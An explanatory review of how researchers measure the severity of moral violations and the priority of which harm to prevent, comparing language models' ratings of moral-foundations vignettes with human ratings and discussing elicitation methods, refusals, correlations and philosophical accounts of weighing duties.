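# How bad a harm is and which harm to prevent first: severity and priority in the moral judgement of language models and humans

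## Two questions about harm, and how people and models are asked them

Moral psychologists study how people judge acts that hurt others or break a rule. They describe an act and ask people a question about it. In recent years researchers have given the same descriptions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people now ask these models for advice and some models act on a user's behalf. Two common questions are how wrong an act is and which of two harms to prevent when it is impossible to prevent both.

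A panel of adults scored two acts from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In the first, a professor gives a student a bad grade just because he dislikes him. In the second, a boy sets traps to kill the stray cats in his neighbourhood. The professor averaged 3.7 and the boy 3.6. Suppose one of those adults gave the professor the higher score but can stop only one of the two acts. She may well choose to stop the boy, because the student can appeal against the grade but killing a cat can't be undone. This is consistent with her scores. She was scoring how wrong each act was, and a professor who abuses his position out of spite earns a high score. Her choice of which act to stop also depends on what happens if nobody steps in, and on whether anyone can repair the harm afterwards. A neighbour who gave the same two scores might help the student instead, on the ground that people come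 before animals, and he would be just as consistent.

Severity is how bad or wrong someone judges a harm to be, taken by itself. Priority is which harm an agent chooses to prevent, or refuses to cause, when it cannot avoid both. A wrongness rating, like the 3.7, measures severity, while a choice of which harm to prevent measures priority. Researchers also often ask models which of two acts is morally worse. This question only compares severity, even though the respondent has to pick one act, because nobody has to do anything about either act.

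### Moral foundations theory and its vignettes

The professor and the boy come from a set of test sentences based on moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. According to the theory, moral judgements are mostly quick, emotional reactions of a few kinds, called foundations, each of which evolved to deal with a recurring problem of social life. The original five are care (dislike of suffering), fairness (dislike of cheating), loyalty to one's group, respect for authority and tradition, and sanctity, which covers purity and disgust. Proponents later added liberty, a concern about domination and coercion. Psychologists still disagree about whether morality divides this way, but the theory doesn't have to be true to be useful for comparing severity with priority. Asking whether one kind of harm outranks another requires a list of kinds, and the theory provides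 one.

Clifford and colleagues published the 132 sentences in 2015 as the moral foundations vignettes. Each has 14 to 17 words and opens with "You see", so that the reader imagines witnessing the act. Of these, 116 each describe a single act that violates a single foundation. The other 16 describe behaviour that is odd but harmless, such as using an old rotary phone, and serve as a baseline. The raters were adults aged 18 to 40 from a national online panel, balanced between liberals, moderates and conservatives. Each read 14 to 16 sentences, scored each on a scale with five labelled points and then picked the main reason why the act was wrong. About 30 people rated each sentence. The team kept a sentence only if at least 60% of its raters named the intended foundation and fewer than 20% named any other single foundation.

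Raters gave a severity score of 3.4 to a student copying a classmate's answers on a make-up exam, and all of them classed it as a fairness violation. A teenage boy chuckling at an amputee on the subway also scored 3.4, and 83% of raters classed it as a care violation. An employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year, a loyalty violation, scored 2.0. The first two cases are the more useful pair for studying priority because they are different kinds of violation with the same severity score, so the scores do not explain a consistent preference for preventing one over the other.

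Such ties are not typical. Loyalty violations averaged 2.0 and sanctity violations 2.8, so comparing two kinds of violation usually means comparing two levels of severity as well. The ratings are also not precise to a tenth of a point. If individual scores for a sentence have a standard deviation of about one point, the average of 30 raters has a standard error of about 0.18, and the professor's lead of 0.1 over the boy could easily be due to chance.

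Later work has used the set with changes. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) split care into physical and emotional harm, as the original ratings suggest one should, which gave it seven kinds. A Polish study, *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, numbered the same five-point scale from 1 to 5, so its 3 corresponds to a 2 on the original scale. It also replaced a disloyal American ambassador in Great Britain with a Polish one in Germany. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave the vignettes to models.

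### Getting an answer out of a language model

A person can answer a question by ticking a box, but a language model answers by producing text one token (a word, part of a word, a digit or similar) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs, and a researcher has to decide at which point in this process to read the answer.

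One way to question a model is to let it write an answer and then classify the answer. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave 28 models 1,367 short scenarios with two possible actions each. They worded each question in three ways and listed the actions in both orders, which makes six forms. They sampled answers to each form repeatedly and used rules to match each answer to one of the actions. The share of samples that match an action, averaged over the six forms, estimates the probability that the model chooses it. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, used the same procedure on 22 newer models with ten samples per form, or 60 per dilemma. A model that picks the first action in 45 of 60 samples gets a probability of 0.75 for that action.

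A researcher can also ask for a numerical rating, which is the closest method to what Clifford's raters did and seems to give fairly stable results. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, had ten recent models rate how acceptable each of two courses of action was in twenty dilemmas. Huang used 24 versions of the rating question, varying the wording, the scale (0–10 or 0–100) and its direction, and subtracted one course's rating from the other's to get a stance between −1 and +1. A model's stance typically moved by 0.10 to 0.21 across equivalent versions.

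Forced choices between two labels move much more. Let *p*₊ be the probability that a model endorses a course when "yes" is the endorsing answer ("do you approve?") and *p*₋ the probability when "no" is ("do you oppose?"). A coherent respondent has *p*₊ = *p*₋. Huang uses *b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋ to measure the pull of the response format, and *z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1 to measure the stance that remains once that pull cancels out. A model that says "no" nine times in ten to both questions has *p*₊ = 0.1 and *p*₋ = 0.9, so *b* = −0.8 and *z* = 0. It strongly favours the word "no" and has no detectable stance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a similar *b* of −0.91, of which −0.70 was associated with the word and −0.21 with the option printed last, although Huang obtained fewer complete sets of answers from it than planned.

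Swapping words and positions can still miss a bias. GPT-5.6-Luna, run without reasoning, had a *b* near zero on the yes/no questions, but when Huang replaced yes and no with the letters A and B and varied which letter stood for which answer, the model leaned towards the affirmative verdict by 0.42. The models' free-text decisions, classified by a separate model, agreed well with the number ratings (a median correlation of 0.87), so the models do seem to have an underlying judgement, though a single yes/no question measures it poorly.

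Wasson and colleagues presented two vignettes, labelled Situation 1 and Situation 2, and asked which was morally worse. They allowed only a number as the reply, rather than yes or no. They ran 126 pairs, each in both orders. The prompt didn't mention preventing either act.

Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities each model assigned to its first token instead of sampling replies. If "1" has probability 0.60 and "2" has 0.20, the probability of choosing Situation 1 is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. One query gives what would take dozens of samples to estimate, and repeating the query gives the same value. However, they had to leave out Anthropic's Claude models, which do not disclose these probabilities. They also had to switch off reasoning in the other models, because a model that reasons first produces its answer long after its first token.

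The first token may not represent a model's answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared first-token choices with written answers to opinion-survey questions. The two disagreed in up to 66.2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and in as few as 13.3% for the 70-billion one. Some replies opened with "Sure" or with a refusal. The prompt could also distort the probabilities. After an example that ended in "Answer: C", the larger model's first token favoured C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, tested eight ways of obtaining closed answers on ten newer open-weight models, which had to predict how particular Americans and Germans had answered political surveys. They relabelled and reversed the options and measured how consistent each method's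 answers remained, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. For the largest models, first-token probabilities reached 0.27, answers restricted by software to the valid options reached 0.74, and free text classified afterwards reached 0.76. *QSTN* (2025), which describes a toolkit for giving questionnaires to models, advises against using token probabilities at all.

Predicting a stranger's vote is a different task from judging an act. The objection that a model might begin its reply with a word like "Sure" instead of a label has little force against Wasson and colleagues, because the labels "1" and "2" together took at least 98% of the first-token probability on average in every model they tested. But, as they note, nobody has checked whether the same models would give the same verdicts after writing out their reasoning.

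### What a refusal does to the data

Models sometimes decline to answer, most often when the question is sensitive. The small Llama 2 model in Wang and colleagues' tests refused 51.4% of the opinion questions and every item in the moral-scenarios part of MMLU, a standard knowledge test. Two of Huang's twenty dilemmas, both about veterinary cases, led to refusals at some providers, and the main comparison uses the other eighteen.

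Researchers usually treat a model's refusal as a missing value and drop it. Suppose a model answers 40 of 60 samples, picking action A in 30 of them, and refuses the other 20. Dropping the refusals gives a probability of 0.75 for A. Had the model answered every time, the figure could have been anywhere from 0.50 to 0.83. The 0.75 is a fair estimate only if the model would have chosen A at the same rate in the 20 samples it refused, and there is rarely a reason to think so. If refusals cluster on the gravest acts, dropping them removes the items on which severity and priority matter most.

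Researchers handle refusals in several ways. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, leaves them out, then repeats the analysis with the most common answer to each item in their place. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) collected moral acceptability ratings in nine languages, and where GPT-4o and DeepSeek refused some Mandarin items, it averaged the remaining models' ratings. Such an average may differ from another language's merely because it includes different models. The worst-case range, used in the example above, shows most openly how much refusals could change a result. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) calculated such ranges for the effect of a user's stated politics on models' answers. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the range was −0.045 to 1.146, so even the direction of the effect was uncertain. A study should at least report how many refusals there were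 and where they occurred, because, as *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) argues, a score computed after refusals are removed cannot show that answers are missing.

First-token probabilities can hide refusals completely. If a model puts 0.03 on "1", 0.01 on "2" and the remaining 0.96 on words that open a refusal, dividing 0.03 by the 0.04 total for the two answers still gives 0.75. The 98% figure rules this out as a general problem for Wasson and colleagues, but readers can't rule it out for a study that doesn't report such a figure. A respondent may also decline to pick a harm because they find both equally bad, which is itself an opinion. For that reason, Huang recorded "no clear commitment" separately from refusals on grounds of policy.

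### What a correlation with human ratings measures

Studies that compare models with people often reduce the comparison to one number, the correlation *r*. Each vignette has a human average and a model score. To calculate *r*, researchers subtract the mean of all the human averages from each vignette's human average, do the same with the model's scores, and multiply the two differences for each vignette. The product is positive when people and the model both rate the act above their own mean, or both below it. The sum of these products, adjusted for how widely each set of scores spreads, gives a value between −1 and +1. At +1 the model's scores rise in a straight line with the human averages, at 0 the two have no straight-line relation, and at −1 the model's scores fall in a straight line as the human averages rise.

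A model's scores can correlate perfectly with people's without matching them. If a model scores every act half a point more leniently than people do, the correlation is exactly 1, so a careful study also reports the average gap in points. The correlation also depends on which items are included. When they include the harmless oddities, which people score near 0, any model that gives cruelty to animals a much higher score than using a rotary phone will correlate highly with people, however it scores cruelty relative to cheating.

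A model can also reverse the order of cases with similar scores even when the correlation is high. People gave the professor 3.7, the boy with the traps 3.6, a girl who takes the car after her curfew against her father's orders 2.5, and the joking employee 2.0. If a model gave them 3.6, 3.7, 2.5 and 2.0, the correlation would be 0.995, but the model would have rated the boy above the professor. Neither set of scores shows which of the two anyone would choose to stop.

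## What severity and priority are, and why they can differ

The professor's act and the boy's act each received a wrongness rating, which scores one act on its own. A researcher can also present the two acts together and ask for a worse-of-two judgement or a prevention choice. In a worse-of-two judgement, the respondent names the act that is morally worse. In a prevention choice, both acts are about to happen, and the respondent picks one to stop, after which the other takes place.

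Severity ratings and judgements about which of two acts is worse both concern severity, so they should agree. Someone who rates the professor's act 4 and the boy's 3 should also say the professor's is worse. If she doesn't, at least one of her answers doesn't reflect her view. The choice of which harm to prevent can also depend on who is choosing. The professor's act is equally wrong whoever hears about it, but the student's mother has a reason to stop it that a stranger lacks.

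### Wrong acts and bad outcomes

People who rate vignettes score how wrong an act is, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a lot of harm will follow if nobody steps in. A man who shoots at his neighbour and misses does something very wrong, even if he only damages a fence. A landslide that kills three hikers is a far worse outcome, even though nobody has done anything wrong.

An act can be seriously wrong even when it leads to a better outcome. Hurka (2019), in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, discusses a doctor who kills one person and uses the organs to save five patients. More people survive than if the doctor had done nothing, yet common-sense morality condemns the killing as very seriously wrong. Hurka supposes that killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least twenty lives. The doctor's act might then be as serious as failing to save twenty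 people, which reflects the full strength of the duty not to kill. Or he might get credit for the five he saved, which reduces the figure to fifteen. Hurka leans towards counting both measures, which gives 17.5 if they have equal weight, though he accepts that fifteen is defensible. Two raters who agree on the facts could therefore score the case differently because they disagree about how much credit the doctor deserves.

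### Should priority follow severity?

It is natural to think that anyone who rates one act as more wrong than another ought to stop that act first. The argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The more wrong an act is, the worse the outcome if it takes place.
2. Someone who can prevent only one of two bad outcomes should prevent the worse one.
3. So someone who can prevent only one of two acts should prevent the more wrong one.

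Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, have a reason to tie an act's wrongness to its outcome, as the argument does. Gustafsson (2016), in *Consequentialism with Wrongness Depending on the Difficulty of Doing Better*, imagines a choice between three acts whose outcomes are worth 100, 99 and 0. Choosing the last seems more wrong than choosing the second, because it loses 100 units of value instead of one. The examples of the missed shot and the doctor show that common-sense judgements of wrongness don't follow outcomes in this way. A researcher could avoid this problem by asking people how bad each outcome is instead of how wrong each act is, but the argument would then depend on the claim that one should always prevent the worse outcome.

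The British philosopher Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, rejected that claim. He held that duties have several independent sources: promises we have made, wrongs we have done, favours we have received, happiness that people have but don't deserve, chances to help others or improve ourselves, and the danger of injuring someone. He called each a prima facie duty, meaning that it would settle what to do if no other duty applied. When these duties conflict, the agent has to judge which is the most pressing.

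Ross supposed that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else, with all other consequences equal. He thought we should keep the promise unless breaking it would do much more good than keeping it. A serious accident justifies missing a trivial appointment with a friend, though the person who misses it still owes the friend some amends.

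A utilitarian can reply that the other consequences are never equal, because every broken promise weakens people's trust in promises. Ross answered by supposing that breaking the promise does just enough extra good to outweigh the loss of trust. The utilitarian then has to recommend breaking it for a tiny net gain, and Ross doubted that anyone really thinks about promises like that. A committed utilitarian may be unmoved, since Ross was appealing to convictions that the utilitarian is willing to give up. But a person can hold Ross's view without contradicting herself. She can agree that one outcome is slightly worse and still have a good reason to prevent the other, so a judgement about severity does not by itself entail one about priority.

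### What a rating leaves out

Some of these reasons are facts about the harm that a one-sentence vignette leaves out. The simplest is the number of victims. An act that scores 3.4 may threaten one person while an act that scores 3.0 threatens fifty, so a person can choose to stop the second act without contradicting her scores.

Probability works in a similar way, since a rater assumes that the act happens, while someone choosing which act to prevent may have to guess how likely each one is. If there is a 10% chance that the professor will go through with the bad grade and a 90% chance that the boy's traps will kill a cat, multiplying each chance by the act's rating gives 0.37 for the professor and 3.24 for the boy. This calculation treats an act rated 4 as twice as wrong as one rated 2, which the five-point scale was not designed to support. Hurka, however, thinks our intuitions give us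 rough measures of this kind, enough to say that murder is more than ten times as serious as breaking a promise.

He also discusses the philosopher Frank Jackson's example of a doctor with three drugs. One of the first two will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but the doctor can't tell which is which. The third is safe and will cure him almost entirely. The doctor should clearly give the third drug, even though one of the others is certain to be better. Someone choosing under uncertainty has to consider how bad each mistake would be as well as how likely it is.

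Reversibility matters because a person who can stop only one harm may be able to repair the other later. Ross thought that someone who breaks a promise, even for good reason, has a duty to make it up to the other person. This is possible after a missed lunch but not after a death.

Other reasons depend on how the person choosing is related to the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey *Weighing Reasons* covers amplifiers, which are facts that give a reason more weight without being reasons themselves. In one of its examples, you can save either Christy or both Amelia and Bedelia. If Christy is your child, many philosophers hold that you may save her, and perhaps that you must, because being her parent amplifies your reason to protect her. You don't have to think that her death would be worse than the deaths of the other two. Attenuators reduce a reason's weight. For instance,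 a person's need for help may count for less if it is their own fault.

Harm to the person choosing can also make priority differ from severity. Many people think that a child's death is worse than severe burns, but that it is permissible to avoid such burns by staying out of a burning building with a child inside. Tucker (2022), following the philosopher Josh Gert, explains such cases by giving each reason two weights. Its justifying weight is its power to make an act permissible, and its requiring weight is its power to make an act obligatory. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500 and a requiring weight of 5, while saving the child has 100 of each. Staying outside is permissible because the justifying weight of avoiding the burns (500) exceeds the requiring weight of saving the child (100). Going in is also permissible,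 because the justifying weight of saving the child (100) exceeds the requiring weight of avoiding the burns (5). If both acts are permissible, someone's choice between them doesn't show which one she thinks is morally better.

Many people also believe that causing a harm is worse than allowing one. Ross thought the duty not to injure others was more binding than the duty to help them, and that we should not in general kill one person to keep another alive or steal from one to give to another. The distinction makes no difference when someone chooses which of two other people's acts to stop, because she allows one harm either way. It matters when she would have to hurt someone herself to prevent a harm. Asking whether to push a man in front of a trolley therefore measures something different from asking which of two strangers' acts to stop, and researchers shouldn't pool the results.

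Rights similarly limit what one may do to a person to prevent harm. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you can save five lives only by beating up a man called Jerry. His right not to be beaten and the five lives may be on a par, meaning that neither outweighs the other and a small improvement on one side, such as a sixth life, doesn't settle the matter. The philosopher Ruth Chang developed this idea, which remains controversial. If it is correct, a person may reasonably choose either way.

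A gap between severity and priority is defensible when the person can point to something that affects the choice but not the rating, such as more victims, a better chance of success, a harm that can't be undone, a promise, or a child of her own. Otherwise it looks like a mistake. If she rates one act as clearly more wrong and then names the other as morally worse, no fact about her or the victims can reconcile the two answers. A choice also looks like a mistake if it reverses when a researcher rewords the question without changing its meaning or swaps the order of the options. Such a reversal violates procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking produce the same ordering.

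Suppose someone always prevents physical harm rather than unfairness, even when she rates the two acts as equally bad, they are equally likely, and they have the same number of victims. This is not incoherent, because Ross's theory allows one kind of duty to be more binding than another. But she could have rated the physical harm as worse and didn't, so we would want to know what besides severity explains her choice.

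### A formula for choices

A simple formula separates the effect of severity on a choice from the effect of the kind of harm:

P(prevent *i* rather than *j*) = σ(β(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ) + γᵢ − γⱼ)

Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the severity ratings of the two harms, and β measures how sensitive the agent's choices are to severity. If β is 0, the agent ignores severity, and if β is very large, even a small difference in severity almost determines the choice. The category weights γᵢ and γⱼ measure how much each kind of harm affects the choice beyond what its rated severity predicts. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns the total into a probability, which is 0.5 when *x* is 0 and approaches 1 as *x* grows.

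Suppose two agents give every vignette the same ratings as Clifford's panel, and both have β = 2. Agent A has no category weights. Agent B gives care violations a weight of 1 and fairness violations a weight of 0. Each must choose whether to stop the teenager who laughs at an amputee, a care violation, or the student who copies exam answers, a fairness violation. Both acts score 3.4, so the severity term is 2 × 0 = 0. Agent A stops the teenager with probability σ(0), or 50%, and agent B with probability σ(1), or 73%.

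| Care violation and fairness violation | Severity ratings | Agent A stops the care violation | Agent B stops the care violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laughing at an amputee, copying exam answers | 3.4 and 3.4 | 50% | 73% |
| Trapping stray cats, giving a spiteful grade | 3.6 and 3.7 | 45% | 69% |
| An invented pair, half a point apart | 2.9 and 3.4 | 27% | 50% |

In the invented pair, the fairness violation is half a point more severe. With β = 2, that contributes −1 to the total, which offsets agent B's category weight of 1. A category weight offsets a severity difference equal to the weight divided by β, so if β were 0.5, the same weight would offset two points of severity. The size of β also depends on the rating scale. Stretching the scale from 0–4 to 0–100 would turn a β of 2 into 0.08 without changing any choices.

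The two agents' ratings are identical, so they correlate perfectly and the average gap between them is zero. No study of ratings could tell the agents apart. Their choices do differ, most of all when the severities are close. If a care violation scored 3.4 and a fairness violation 2.0, agent A would stop the care violation 94% of the time and agent B 98%, a difference that would be hard to detect in a small sample. Estimating β and the weights from real answers requires careful study design.

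A category weight describes a pattern of choices but doesn't explain it. Suppose that the care violations in a study mostly do permanent damage, while people can correct most of the unfair acts. An agent who cares only about permanence will then appear to have a positive weight for care. The formula also assumes that each kind of harm has the same weight in every choice. Ross would have objected that, although promises, reparation and gratitude are especially binding, no general rule fixes how strong each duty is in a particular case. The view that a reason's weight can change with the circumstances is called holism, and it may now be the leading view among philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If holists are right, a category weight is an average over the cases that a researcher happened to include. The formula may also fail to describe someone who regards two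 harms as on a par. It predicts that adding a tenth of a point of severity to one side of an even choice moves agent A from 50% to 55%, but such a person might not move at all.

### Weights and absolute rules

An agent with category weights will favour the lower-weighted category if enough is at stake there. Under lexical priority, one consideration always takes precedence, however much of the other is at stake. The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. Ross attributes such a rule to Kant, for whom duties such as keeping promises and telling the truth may never be broken to relieve distress. Ross argues against it with his example of the accident and the appointment.

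A strict rule can affect severity as well as priority. Hurka points out that on a straightforward reading of Kant's tests, an act either passes or fails, with no degrees of failure. A false promise to have lunch would then be as seriously wrong as murder. People who rate acts from 0 to 4 plainly don't judge severity this way, though some may still follow a strict rule when choosing which harm to prevent first.

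A few choices can't show whether an agent has a strict rule or a large weight. On the five-point scale, two acts can differ by at most 4 points, so with β = 2 severity can contribute at most 8 to the total. An agent with a category weight of 12 would prevent the favoured kind of harm at least 98% of the time, whatever the ratings. To distinguish the two, a researcher has to raise the stakes beyond the range of the scale, usually by adding victims. Many people who refuse to kill one person to save two would accept it to save a billion. For them, the right to life has great weight but not lexical priority. The point at which someone changes her mind gives her trade-off rate, which is how much of one harm she accepts to avoid a given amount of another. In Hurka's example of the doctor, the rate is one killing to twenty lives.

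### Does twice the harm count twice as much?

Rottman and Young (2019), in *Dosage Distinguishes Impurity From Harm*, found that severity doesn't grow in the same way for every kind of harm, which complicates the use of a single trade-off rate. They asked 426 American adults in three studies to rate the wrongness of harmful and impure acts from 0 to 100. Impure acts are roughly those that moral foundations theory counts as violations of sanctity. Each act had a low-dose and a high-dose version, and the same words marked the dose for harmful and impure acts. For example, one person punches another person or 20 other people, and one person inappropriately touches a corpse or 20 corpses.

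In the first study, the high-dose version of a harmful act scored 14.6 points higher than the low-dose version on average, and for impure acts the increase was 4.2 points. In the second, the same participants rated both versions, with a short typing task in between, and the increases were 12.0 for harm and 2.9 for impurity. The third used new acts and much smaller amounts, such as a drop or a teaspoon of a colleague's blood, or of sterile urine in his drink. The increases were 9.4 for harm and 4.4 for impurity. Harmful and impure acts had similar ratings overall, so the difference isn't due to one type of act being rated worse to begin with.

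Dose slightly affected the ratings of impure acts in all three studies, and Rottman and Young accept that the two domains may differ in degree rather than in kind. Each study used only eight harmful and eight impure acts. Matching the amounts doesn't guarantee that the moral difference between them is the same in both domains, since a teaspoon of blood from a knife wound and a teaspoon of urine in a drink do different things to the victim. But the pattern held up with an entirely new set of acts, so it is less likely that a few odd examples produced it.

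These results mean that trade-off rates depend on the dose. Suppose that a harmful act and an impure act have equal ratings at the low dose, and that agent A, who has no category weights, must choose which to prevent. Converted to the five-point scale, the first study's increases are about 0.58 points for harm and 0.17 for impurity. Agent A therefore prevents the harmful act 50% of the time at the low dose but 70% of the time at the high dose, where the harmful act is more severe than the impure one. A researcher who collected ratings at the low dose and choices at the high dose would conclude that agent A gives harm a category weight of about 0.8, even though agent A chooses by severity alone.

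The results also don't suggest that people give purity lexical priority. If people chose as they rate, an impure act that took priority over a small harm would lose that priority as the doses of both grew. But Rottman and Young collected only ratings, which don't show what their participants would have chosen. One of their impure acts is drawing graffiti on either two or 50 churches. A participant might rate the two versions almost equally wrong but still, if she could stop only one vandal, choose the one who planned to target 50 churches.

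## Do models rate single acts as people do?

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compared the moral ratings of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, with those of people. It used 464 short scenarios with average human ratings from five published papers, including Clifford's vignettes. The acts ranged from saving someone from an oncoming car to stealing a parking space and worse, and the rating scale ran from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). The researchers gave GPT-3.5 another 16 scenarios as examples, then had it rate the 464. Its ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.95. In one of the five datasets, they could also compare the model with separate age groups and genders, and the correlations stayed above 0.93.

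The team had expected a poor match and called the result "just one anecdote". They checked that the model hadn't memorised the scenarios. They suggested that it matched people well because moral judgements depend heavily on a few features that are easy to detect in a text, such as whether someone acted on purpose, caused damage and had a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 did worse where considerations compete, which is where someone's priorities matter most. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team but the model didn't, perhaps because loyalty conflicts with good sportsmanship in that case. The model also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

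Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, accepted the correlation but denied that it supports replacing people with models. They argued that when a model gives a surprising rating to a new vignette, only new human ratings can show whether some people would judge the act that way or the model has reacted to an irrelevant detail. They added that a model's training data captures moral opinion from a fixed period in the past, while opinion keeps changing. Their first point also applies to studies of how severely a model rates harms, because a good match with human ratings on familiar acts may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

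### High correlations with large gaps

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises a paper in *Scientific Reports* by Matthew Grizzard and his team. They compared how the same version of GPT-3.5, the later GPT-4o and 940 people rated 60 moral, immoral or neutral situations. Both models' ratings correlated highly with the human averages, but there were clear gaps on 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

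The models also gave many situations the same score. One used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. With nine scores, at least 171 of the 1,770 possible pairs of situations must be tied, and the ratings can't be used to tell which act in those pairs is worse.

How far models differ from people may also depend on the kind of violation. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* reports scores from 21 models, all from 2025 or earlier, for the 116 vignettes that describe a violation. The models ranked the six foundations roughly as people did. But on average they scored violations of care, fairness and liberty as more severe than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less severe. The gap was largest for loyalty, possibly because many loyalty violations involve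 telling an awkward truth and developers train their models to be honest, though nobody has tested this explanation. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human averages. All the comparisons use a single human sample.

Such gaps can change the order of acts. Suppose a model scores every fairness violation 0.3 points higher than people do and every loyalty violation 0.3 points lower. It orders the acts within each kind as people do, but it puts a fairness violation above any loyalty violation that people rated up to 0.6 points worse. If a researcher then used human ratings to explain the model's prevention choices, with β = 2, the 0.6 points would look like a category weight of 1.2 in favour of fairness, even if the model simply chose whichever act it rated as worse. A researcher therefore needs the model's own ratings to find its category weights.

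### Changing a few words

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that models do well on published scenarios because their training data contains similar sentences. They took 30 scenarios from the 2023 study and changed a few words in each to alter its meaning substantially. One rewrite changed a single letter, so that a man who cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him" now does it "to shave him". They assigned 374 American adults at random to rate either the originals or the rewritten versions from −4 to 4. Four models rated both sets ten times.

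The models' correlations with people were between 0.97 and 0.99 on the original scenarios, but between 0.46 and 0.64 on the rewritten versions. When the wording changed, people's average rating of a scenario moved by 2.20 points. The change was 0.42 points for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 1.18 for Meta's Llama 3.1. The fourth model, Centaur, is a version of Llama trained on about ten million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. Its average rating moved by 1.25 points, hardly more than Llama's.

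| Original act and rewritten act | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Setting traps to kill stray cats, then rats | −2.78, then 1.24 | −3.96, then −1.59 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully, then rightfully, convicted prisoners | 2.60, then −1.35 | 3.86, then 3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut on a marathon course to win, then running on the course to win | −2.51, then 1.22 | −3.80, then −3.90 |
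| Closing the lift door on an elderly neighbour, then on an elderly mosquito | −2.36, then 1.22 | −3.47, then −3.28 |

Schröder and colleagues concluded that models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, replied that many of the rewritten scenarios, such as the one about the mosquito, make little sense to people either. They wrote 72 new versions of older scenarios, varying how much the act helped or harmed, how vulnerable the victim was and whether the person acted intentionally. A representative sample of 727 Americans rated the old and new versions, as did three OpenAI models and Qwen-3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The models' ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.97 to 0.98 on the old scenarios and 0.89 to 0.95 on the new ones.

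Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini. It reached 0.94 on the new scenarios from 2026 but 0.53 on the rewritten ones from 2025, so much of the difference between the studies' results probably comes from the scenarios. Participants found Schröder's rewritten scenarios more confusing than the new set (average ratings of 2.70 and 1.58) and disagreed more about how to rate them.

Confusion may not explain everything, however. The models' ratings of Schröder's rewritten scenarios were further from people's than their ratings of the originals, by 1.08 points on average. Taking confusion into account reduced this difference to 0.63 points, which was still statistically significant. Taking people's disagreement into account as well reduced it to 0.44 points, and it was no longer significant. But with only 30 pairs of scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for this last figure ran from −0.21 to 1.08, so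 confusion and disagreement might explain the whole difference or none of it. Confusion also seems unlikely to explain why GPT-4o-mini rated a campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners almost as highly as one to free innocent prisoners, since the scenario is easy enough to understand.

### Asking a model what people would say

The 2026 reply also addressed the criticism that models fail to reflect how much people disagree. Researchers often ask a model the same question hundreds of times and treat the answers as if they came from hundreds of people. A model's answers tend to repeat, so their distribution is too narrow. Dillion and colleagues compared this method, using 500 repetitions per scenario, with asking each model directly what proportion of participants would choose each point on the scale, or what the average and standard deviation of the ratings would be.

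The error is the share of answers that would have to move to another point on the scale to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. Questioning GPT-5, released in August 2025, repeatedly gave an error of 54%, while asking it for proportions gave 27%. The best method varied by model. Qwen gave usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, and they were not much more accurate than its repeated answers, but asking it for an average and a standard deviation reduced the error from 63% to 37%.

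However, a model gives its own verdict when it rates an act and predicts other people's verdicts when it estimates proportions. It could predict accurately that most people consider disloyalty a minor wrong and still rate it as a grave one. Better predictions of human ratings are useful to a psychologist piloting a survey, but they don't bring the model's own severity ratings closer to people's. Users also can't rely on a model's confidence to show which of its ratings are far from the human average. GPT-5 tended to be less confident about acts on which people disagreed, but its confidence had no detectable relation to how far its rating was from the average.

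### More recent evidence

Some studies from 2026 compare severity more coarsely. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) gives each of 229 acts a severity level and includes a labelling prompt that defines the levels. The paper's levels matched the median of three human annotators exactly for 207 acts and to within one level for 228. Individual annotators agreed with one another on 89% of comparisons. The agreement is close, but it doesn't show whether models and people see the same differences between acts on the same level.

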